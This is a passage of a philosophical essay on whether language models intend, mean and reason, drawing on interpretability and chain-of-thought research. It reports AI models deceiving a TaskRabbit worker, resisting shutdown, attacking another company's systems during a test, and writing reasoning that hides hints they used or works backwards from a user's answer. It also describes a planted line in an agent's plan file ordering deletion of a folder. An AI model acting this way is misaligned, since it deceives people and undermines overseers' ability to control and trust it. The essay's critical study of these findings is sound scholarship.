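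A chatbot will give a fluent answer to almost any "why?", so the answer alone is weak evidence of intention. But Anscombe's test doesn't require an answer. She was willing to ascribe intentions to animals, because we naturally say that a cat is crouching and creeping along in order to catch a bird. The act must have the right structure, with one thing done for the sake of another. We can look for this structure in an agent without asking it anything. If it is opening backups in order to find a missing report, it should stop once somebody puts the report back.

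Bratman adds an account of how intentions work over time. Suppose that a woman decides at noon to buy bread before the baker closes at six. Her intention has four marks:

1. It *settles a question*. She stops weighing up whether to go.
2. It *resists reconsideration*. She doesn't reopen the matter whenever she passes a café, though she would if she heard that the baker was ill.
3. It *prompts planning of means*. She has to work out when to leave and whether she needs cash.
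4. It *rules out conflicting options*. She turns down a phone call at a quarter to six.

These marks require that something about the woman at noon still affects her at a quarter to six, but none of them refers to consciousness or a brain.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The shortest-lived candidate for an intention in a language model lasts about one line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had guessed that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote word by word, without much forethought. They then found that in its couplet about a carrot, features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

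They then altered those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit", and it also changed the words leading up to the ending. It would otherwise have written "like a", which prepares for a comparison with a rabbit but not for "habit". The researchers also injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote of a meadow's "verdant green". The same changes had no such effect at other positions in the text.

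This is good evidence for Bratman's third mark, since the model had an ending in view and chose earlier words that would lead to it. The evidence for the other marks is weaker. Two candidate rhymes were active at once, so the model may not have settled on one at the line break. Because the researchers changed the plan themselves, the experiment doesn't show how firmly the model would have kept to it. An experimenter could test this by inserting a few words that make "rabbit" awkward and seeing whether the model finds another route to it or switches to a different rhyme.

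Not every model plans like this. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the original researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of their poems. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A model must have an internal representation of a later word, and that representation must cause the model to write both the word itself (forward planning) and earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). The second condition excludes cases that only look like planning. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is".

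Hanna and Ameisen tested open Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only models with at least 14 billion weights did this reliably. Switching off the features for "accountant" made these models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying such features by five helped smaller models that had failed. So some Qwen models plan one word ahead. When writing couplets, however, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to reach it.

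Other researchers disagree about how common planning is. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports that in smaller models, altering the line break could change the next word but not the rhyme, which the models seemed to choose only when they reached it. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

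Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement. Some of the evidence comes from steering, in which researchers push the model's activations towards a rhyme. Steering shows that a model can work towards an ending it is given, but not that it normally chooses one in advance. The 70 per cent figure for Claude has the same limitation. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence because it removed something the model had come up with itself.

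### A plan in a file

An agent's written plan is a longer-lasting candidate for its intention. Suppose an agent has to restore a missing report. It writes a file with four steps: find Tuesday's backup, copy the report to a separate folder, check that it opens, and put it back. When the conversation grows too long, the software starts a new one, and the model reads the file and carries on.

The agent's file alone cannot be an intention, and neither can a shopping list. But the man's intention to buy eggs may depend partly on his list, if he would otherwise forget them. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes a similar case for belief. It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. The paper argues that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for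 him what memory does for other people. On this view, the agent's intention would consist of the file together with the model's readiness to act on it. Bratman's marks of intention can then be used to judge whether that readiness is of the right kind.

| Mark | What to expect if the agent intends to follow the plan | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Settles a question | After reading the file, it goes straight to Tuesday's backup | It compares all the backups again in every new conversation |
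| Resists reconsideration | It keeps to the plan when a user mentions another backup in passing, but changes it if Tuesday's turns out to be damaged | It drops the plan at any remark, or never changes it |
| Prompts planning of means | It works out which program will open the report | It stops because the file doesn't name a program |
| Rules out conflicting options | Asked to free up disk space, it keeps Tuesday's backup until it has finished | It deletes the backup and then tries to use it |

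Anscombe's two lists provide a further test. Suppose the agent skips the third step, checking that the report opens, and later notices the gap. The file is working as a plan if the agent goes back and does the step, and as a record if it just deletes the step so that the file matches what it did.

The case is more troubling if a colleague opens the file overnight and adds a line telling the agent to delete the original folder. If the agent obeys whatever it finds there, the file is less like a memory of its own decision than a noticeboard where anyone can post orders. Otto could also fall for a forged entry, so being deceivable doesn't rule out having an intention. But we would expect him to notice an entry that made no sense given what he was trying to do. An agent that questioned the new line because it would defeat the purpose of the other four would be treating the plan as its own.

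This is one intention only if the same thinker persists from one conversation to the next. If not, the file is like the notes a nurse leaves for the night shift, which the next nurse can read and form an intention of their own. Something would then intend to restore the report in each conversation, but no single intention would last through both.

### Whether a model's words mean anything

The plan can guide the agent in this way only if its words mean something to the agent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anything a language model writes has a literal meaning:

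1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions to communicate.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. Therefore what language models write has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant. They extend this argument to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages. The intention can be implicit, which on their account means that the speaker's thought explains her choice of words. She need not consciously think about communicating.

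Their argument for the second premise is that a model receives "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network can also learn from protein sequences, and nothing in its input indicates which kind of data it has. They conclude that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

The point about "bat" holds only for the model's initial vector. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) explains that later layers replace this vector with one that reflects the surrounding words. The model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these could explain its choice of words, which is roughly what an implicit intention requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that such states represent patterns in text, not bats. But that is a claim about what models represent, and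 experiments like the one with Othello-GPT are relevant to it.

The argument also isn't independent evidence that models lack intentions, because that is its second premise. Someone who is more confident that the outputs are meaningful can accept the first premise and reject the second.

Lederman and Mahowald first consider how far one can explain meaning without ascribing intentions to the model. If a page of a biography blows into a photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Similarly, a model's words could get their meaning from its training text, even in new sentences, provided the model reliably turns intelligible text into intelligible text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model would learn the same weights from a language with the same word patterns but different meanings, so it isn't sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make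 the same marks whatever they meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. Their better objection is that a model, unlike a photocopier, rearranges the text.

Newly invented names are harder to explain as cases where a model copies a name's reference from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, belonged to the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror, and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him, so the model can't have copied its reference. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

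On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might supply the intention, and find a difficulty with each:

- *People who gave feedback in training.* Models without this training can probably invent names too.
- *Developers.* One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could refer to anything.
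- *Users.* A program that generates random prompts might happen to produce the request for a new name, with nobody intending anything by it.
- *Readers.* If readers' interpretations were enough, a frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rainy days would be speaking English.

If the model itself has intentions, the difficulty disappears. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat invented names as some evidence that it does, and point out that interpretationists already have reason to think so.

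Hattiangadi and Schoubye can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. They think that readers give a model's text an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as they might with a sentence that an ant had traced in the sand. Their view is consistent, and the example can't refute it. But the ant would have traced its sentence by accident, whereas GPT-4 produced a name and a set of facts that fit one man in response to a request. The readers' pretence doesn't explain that success. The explanation may still not require an intention, since a computer can label a new file "Untitled 3" and later find it by that label.

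Grindrod takes a position between these two. He adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the thing named, and its consumers, who rely on the producers. Everyone alive today, for example, is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers too, and can use existing words meaningfully without intending to communicate. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, partly to settle which meaning of an ambiguous word they were using. Grindrod suggests that later events might settle this instead, as when a text about a bat goes on to mention its wings.

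His account doesn't easily cover "Marion Starlight", because somebody has to start a naming practice before anyone can be a consumer of it. But the agent's plan uses old words such as "backup" and "report", so the plan could have a meaning on his account even if the puzzle about new names is unsolved.

### Apes, actors and scheming

Ascribing intentions to a model matters most when researchers accuse it of "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers or users would not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Admirers took this as a new compound word, but she might have signed "water" and then "bird"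 because she saw both.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about teaching sign language to apes, and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He then recorded all of Nim's sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unwittingly prompting Nim, and that Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was little more than a repeated request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

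Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that ascribes more of a mind than the results support. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get him to solve a CAPTCHA. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. In other experiments, researchers told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a model instructed to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If that model is inconsistent just as often, the resistance may show only that contradictory instructions produce mixed results.

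They also compare models to actors. An actor who plays a dictator is willing to lock up dissidents on stage, but we can't infer from this what he would do offstage. The comparison is a good reason to test a model outside the story that produced the behaviour. But an actor still has intentions while performing, such as the intention to finish the scene, so the comparison gives us no reason to think that models have none.

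Summerfield and colleagues anticipate and answer eight objections. One is that models' written reasoning openly shows them scheming. They accept that this is suggestive, but reply that the text may only partly reflect how a model reached its decision. Another is that the danger is great enough to justify acting on weak evidence. They answer that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't change how we assess the evidence for it. They are right, though we can still take precautions while admitting that the evidence is weak. They also concede that chimpanzees, unlike AI models, were not rapidly becoming more capable. Findings about the models of 2024 may therefore be only weak evidence for or against scheming in later ones.

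Summerfield and colleagues are less convincing when they answer the objection that a model can scheme *because* it is following instructions. They reply that such behaviour is much less worrying and shouldn't be called scheming. It may well be less worrying, since developers could stop it by changing the instructions. But following an instruction doesn't rule out intention, since an accountant who hides a loss because her employer told her to still intends to hide it.

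In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents which had attacked another company's systems during a test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test was scored, not by stealing the answers. Taken literally, this implies that the agents chose their steps in order to learn about the scoring, that they would have tried another way in if the first had failed, and that they would have had little reason to attack if somebody had explained the scoring beforehand. Logs of the attack can provide evidence about the steps and any second attempts. To find out what the agents would have done with the explanation, someone has to explain the scoring to them and rerun the test in a secure copy of the same environment.

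## Reasoning

An agent that intends to restore a deleted report has to choose a backup. It might work out from the log that Tuesday's backup is the last one from before the deletion, or it might open Tuesday's because that file comes first in the list. It finds the report either way. Saying that the agent *reasoned* its way to Tuesday's backup is a claim about how it chose, so finding the report isn't enough to confirm it. Choosing the wrong backup wouldn't refute it either, since people often reason their way to wrong answers.

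Reasoning happens in steps, so it depends more on a succession of states than belief or intention does. Two characters in Hume's *Dialogues* held that a thinker must go through successive states, and a running model does. But a rotting turnip does too, so something more must be true of the steps for them to count as reasoning.

### Boghossian's taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) begins with an everyday example. He wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. A belief isn't inferred from others just because it comes after them, or even because they cause it. In an example Boghossian takes from Alvin Plantinga, someone believes that he sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief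 helped cause the second, but he didn't infer the second from the first.

Even a direct causal link between two thoughts does not make one an inference from the other. Boghossian imagines a depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and immediately causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. He argues that to infer, the thinker must also take his premises to support his conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition.

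The condition explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. An ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem without going through the proof. By the same standard, a model that states a theorem correctly because the theorem was in its training text has not inferred it.

It is hard to say what taking is. If it were a belief about premises and conclusions, young children could not reason. Boghossian describes a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. The boy thinks his friend would not have left it beside his own hiding place, and concludes that the friend must be behind the hedge. That looks like reasoning, though the boy may have no concept of a premise. Philip Pettit accepted a requirement of roughly this kind and concluded that the simple robots he was discussing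 cannot reason, because they can't ask themselves whether one proposition is consistent with another. A language model can at least write down that question and answer it, so Pettit's argument would need a further premise to cover language models.

### The Tortoise's regress

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows what goes wrong if taking is one more thing that the thinker accepts. The Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid:

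(A) If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.

(B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise still wants to know why he must accept Z, so Achilles has to add (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later they have written down a thousand and one steps and are no nearer to Z.

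Most philosophers conclude from this that a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion at some point, and that accepting another statement is not such a move. Boghossian therefore looks for a way of taking the premises to support the conclusion that doesn't add another premise. He finds it natural to say that a reasoner follows a rule, such as the rule that leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". But following a rule seems to involve knowing what it requires, noticing that the present case falls under it, and concluding what to do. That last step is an inference, so the regress starts again. He also rejects treating rule-following as just a disposition to make the right transitions, because inference would then be only one thought causing another. In the end he inclines to treat rule-following as unanalysable.

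If nobody can say what taking consists in, it is difficult to check that a model lacks it, and so difficult to use the taking condition against machines. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a less mysterious account, on which a system can implicitly take its premises to support its conclusion if rules built into its architecture guide it from one language-like representation to another. Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise gives this account some support, since a thinker who always had to consult a rule before using it would never reach a conclusion.

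*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) rejects the taking condition as a test for theories of inference and proposes that these theories should instead explain why certain remarks sound absurd. Someone who says "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are wet" seems as confused as someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Observers can look for this sort of confusion without first deciding what taking is. The model that solved problems with a false law of gravity and then called the law false came fairly close to this confusion, though it did not use the law and reject it in the same remark.

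Boghossian's claim covers only conscious, voluntary reasoning. He allows that a purely causal account may fit fast, automatic thinking. He also grants elsewhere that a quick inference like the one about the rain seems to involve no separate state of taking. So anyone who uses his argument to deny that a model reasons must either show that the model is not conscious or explain why the word "reasoning" should apply only to conscious thinking.

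### Hume's dogs

Hume's account in the *Treatise* requires much less. He thinks it obvious that animals reason (1.3.16.1). A dog infers from its master's tone of voice that he is angry and will punish it (1.3.16.6). The inference rests on experience. If a beating follows one signal for some time and then follows another, the dog changes its conclusions to match (1.3.16.7). Hume is sure that the dog draws these conclusions by custom alone, without perceiving any real connection between the signal and the beating or having an argument that the future will resemble the past.

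Hume then applies the same account to people. He thinks a theory of a mental operation that people share with animals must be false if it requires more subtlety than animals have (1.3.16.3). Children and uneducated adults reason too, so the theory must also fit them. He concludes that reason is "a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls" that carries us along a train of ideas (1.3.16.9). He would therefore not find it odd if a reasoner couldn't say why their premises support their conclusion.

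A language model meets this standard easily, perhaps too easily, since training adjusts it to what has regularly followed what. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has a custom in Hume's sense, but few people would call the transition reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe Nicholas Shea's distinction between transitions that depend on the particular contents involved, as this one does, and transitions that use a procedure that works the same way whatever the contents are, as the rule about "if p, then q" does.

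Researchers have found general procedures in networks trained for the purpose. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner report, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) learned to trace variables through short programs. For example, given that a is 5, b is a and c is b, it had to output the value of c. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but later it developed a mechanism that followed the chain of assignments regardless of the names and values. The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. They can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but world knowledge can override it when a valid conclusion is false. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they already believe its conclusion.

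### How many steps a model can take

A train of ideas, in Hume's sense, can continue for as long as a person has patience, but a neural network's number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence during a single forward pass. A longer question adds parallel computation without raising that limit.

Iterated squaring shows why it matters that a model can write down intermediate results. Starting from 3, each step squares the current number and keeps the remainder after division by 55, which gives 3, 9, 26, 16, 36 and so on. Somebody who notices that 55 is 5 times 11 can find a shortcut. But if the divisor is the product of two very large unknown primes, nobody knows how to reach the thousandth squaring without doing nearly all of them in order. A model with 80 layers that managed one squaring per layer would complete only 80 in one pass, but if it writes each remainder down,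 the next pass can start from there. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, suggest that each written token can serve as a kind of recurrent state, meaning a result that the network feeds back into itself.

They work out what a transformer could do in principle with different numbers of written steps, where n is the length of the input:

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
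|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory (proportional to log n) |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and perhaps more |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs and detect, for instance, whether most of them are on. These circuits can carry out many operations at once, but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

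These theorems assume that the number of layers stays the same as the input grows and that the network stores its numbers with limited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal's results about what the written steps add also assume a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual architecture. The claim that a model without written steps cannot solve certain problems depends on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

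The theorems also imply little about problems of any particular length. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a solver is given a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all the cups. Computer scientists conjecture that no circuit in TC⁰ can track the ball through lists of every length. But a solver can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for a thousand shuffles. An 80-layer model might have enough layers to do this.

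Li and colleagues trained small transformers on problems like these. Models that did not write out their steps either needed many layers to combine permutations, perform iterated squaring and evaluate circuits, or failed altogether. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers. The models could add numbers and keep the remainder, which a network can do in parallel, without writing out their steps.

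A fixed number of layers is no reason to deny that a model can go through a long series of dependent steps, provided that it writes as it goes. People also extend their reasoning by writing. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) considers proofs that are too long to hold in mind, so the reader has to write down the steps and look them over. Following Tyler Burge, he holds that memory here only preserves the earlier steps and adds no support for the conclusion. A model's reliance on its own text is likewise unobjectionable if the text preserves steps that the model goes on to use.

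A language model can carry out some steps in sequence within a single forward pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and then helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step that never appeared in the text.

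### Adding 36 and 59

Hume argued that since animals act as people do, the inner causes must be alike too (1.3.16.3). Lindsey and colleagues found a case where this inference fails for a language model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it replied "95" without writing any steps. One route inside the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

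When the model was asked how it had got the answer, its output described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, but the researchers saw no sign of it in the computation. The model probably learned to explain addition from people who wrote about carrying the 1, while its ability to add came from whatever adjustments to the weights reduced its errors.

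The model had not just memorised the sum, because the part that handles last digits also works in other contexts, such as finding the year of a journal volume from its number. By Shea's standard this is a fairly general procedure, though it has very few steps in sequence. A person who estimates a sum and then checks the last digit would be reasoning in much the same way. The model's account of its method was false, but that doesn't show that it had no method.

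The model wrote this account after it had answered. Text written before the answer could be different, because the model can use it to reach the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that such text is only sometimes accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model actually calculated 0.8 and used the result. They also asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, which it can't do unaided. If the user mentioned having got 4, the model wrote a cosine that would lead to 4, and the trace showed that it had worked through the steps backwards from the user's answer, in the reverse of the order it wrote down.

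### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test how often a model's chain of thought omits something that influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the same multiple-choice question with and without the hint, select the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave a subtle hint by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern.

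In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to produce long chains of thought mention the hints they use to answer questions. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. Others suggested that the model had improper access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. For the improper hints, the rates were 20 and 29 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were on average longer than those that included it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

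A hint in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer within a single pass, without the model having to write anything about it, so these rates do not mean that three-quarters of what such models write is false. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR changed the experiment so that a model had to do some complicated work before it could use the hint. The models then nearly always showed that work. This would be expected from the theorems about serial computation, since steps that don't fit into one pass have to leave some trace in the text. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a long problem than of why it preferred one option to another.

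People would do badly in the first kind of experiment too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had influenced them. The paper also discusses an older experiment by Norman Maier, even closer to the hint studies, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier brushed against one cord and set it swinging. Most of them soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it, but fewer than a third said that his movement had helped them, and one psychology professor reported thinking of monkeys swinging through trees.

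Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their behaviour, they often apply a common theory about what causes such behaviour instead of observing the cause. The model's claim that it carried the 1 seems to arise in a similar way. Nobody infers from these experiments that people cannot reason, and it would be just as hasty to infer that models cannot reason from the hints they leave out of their explanations. The comparison doesn't support the claim that models do reason, though, because there is evidence that people reason that doesn't depend on their reports.

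### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

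On the easiest puzzles, models with long chains of thought did no better than ordinary versions of the same models, and sometimes did worse. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely, which the Apple researchers called a collapse. Shortly before the collapse, the models began to write less, though they had plenty of room left. Giving them the correct algorithm hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the 31 moves of the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11.

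In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen found faults in the design. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, but the researchers had scored every attempt at these versions as a failure. For the Tower of Hanoi, they had asked for a complete list of moves, and some models' answers broke off with a note that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models succeeded with fifteen discs, which takes 32,767 moves.

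A collapse can also come from small slips. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its slips are independent, it solves the puzzle with probability

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 77 per cent for eight discs, 36 per cent for ten and less than 2 per cent for twelve. A careful person who understood the method perfectly would show the same sort of decline. But this explanation doesn't cover everything, since it gives no reason for the models to write less as the puzzles got harder.

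*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, partly supports both sides. Once the researchers left out the impossible river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs, even when they could work through the moves a few at a time. The original river-crossing results are therefore no evidence against reasoning, but the difficulty with the discs is partly real and shows that these models were poor at carrying out a long routine step by step. The models could write a program that solves the disc puzzle, which shows that they had the method available, though they may have remembered the program because textbooks print it so often.

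Results in mathematics have answered some of the broader doubts. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues graded the proofs that models wrote for that spring's United States olympiad, and nearly all the models scored below 5 per cent. In July, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These results show that language models can write long, valid proofs for new problems, and that their collapse on puzzles did not mark a general ceiling. A new proof is also better evidence of reasoning than a correct numerical answer, because every line has to follow from earlier ones, and a system that was not sensitive to which statements support which would rarely manage that.

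These results leave doubts about the process. Examiners grade only the written proof, and a model may have found the key idea in a way that the proof doesn't record. Success on hard problems also doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics could still fail variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Newer models may well get those variations right, but critics who find new ones that the models fail can fairly question how general the procedure is.

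### Whether the intermediate text is thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning". Companies display this text under labels such as "thinking", and users naturally read it as a record of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the text may help a model reach correct answers without meaning what it appears to mean. They worry that the label gives users unwarranted confidence in the answers.

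Millière and Buckner's best evidence comes from experiments by Kaya Stechly and colleagues, who trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of a standard search algorithm. The trained models often found a correct path after writing invalid steps. Other models, trained on steps from a different maze, did about as well, or better on some unfamiliar mazes. Millière and Buckner contrast this with a person working on paper, who relies on what she writes at one step to work out the next. If a model does just as well with irrelevant steps, it can't be using them in that way.

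In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained transformers to write a row of dots before answering, which let the models solve problems they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. The extra positions give the network more room to compute in parallel. But a dot carries no result from one pass to the next, so dots can't replace the written remainders in a long series of squarings.

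The objection is therefore strongest where the model doesn't need the text's content to reach its answer. Small networks trained on mazes show only that intermediate text can be useless as a record. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' chains of thought and checked whether the final answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

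An engineer could use the same method on the agent that chose Tuesday's backup. Suppose the agent wrote in its chain of thought that somebody deleted the report on Wednesday morning, and that the last backup before then is Tuesday's. She could change "Wednesday" to "Tuesday" in that text and let the agent continue. If it opens Monday's backup, the sentence about the deletion was one of its premises. If it goes back to the log and corrects the date, it is treating the sentence as something that needs support. If it opens Tuesday's backup without comment, she should look for the real cause elsewhere, perhaps in the order of the files.
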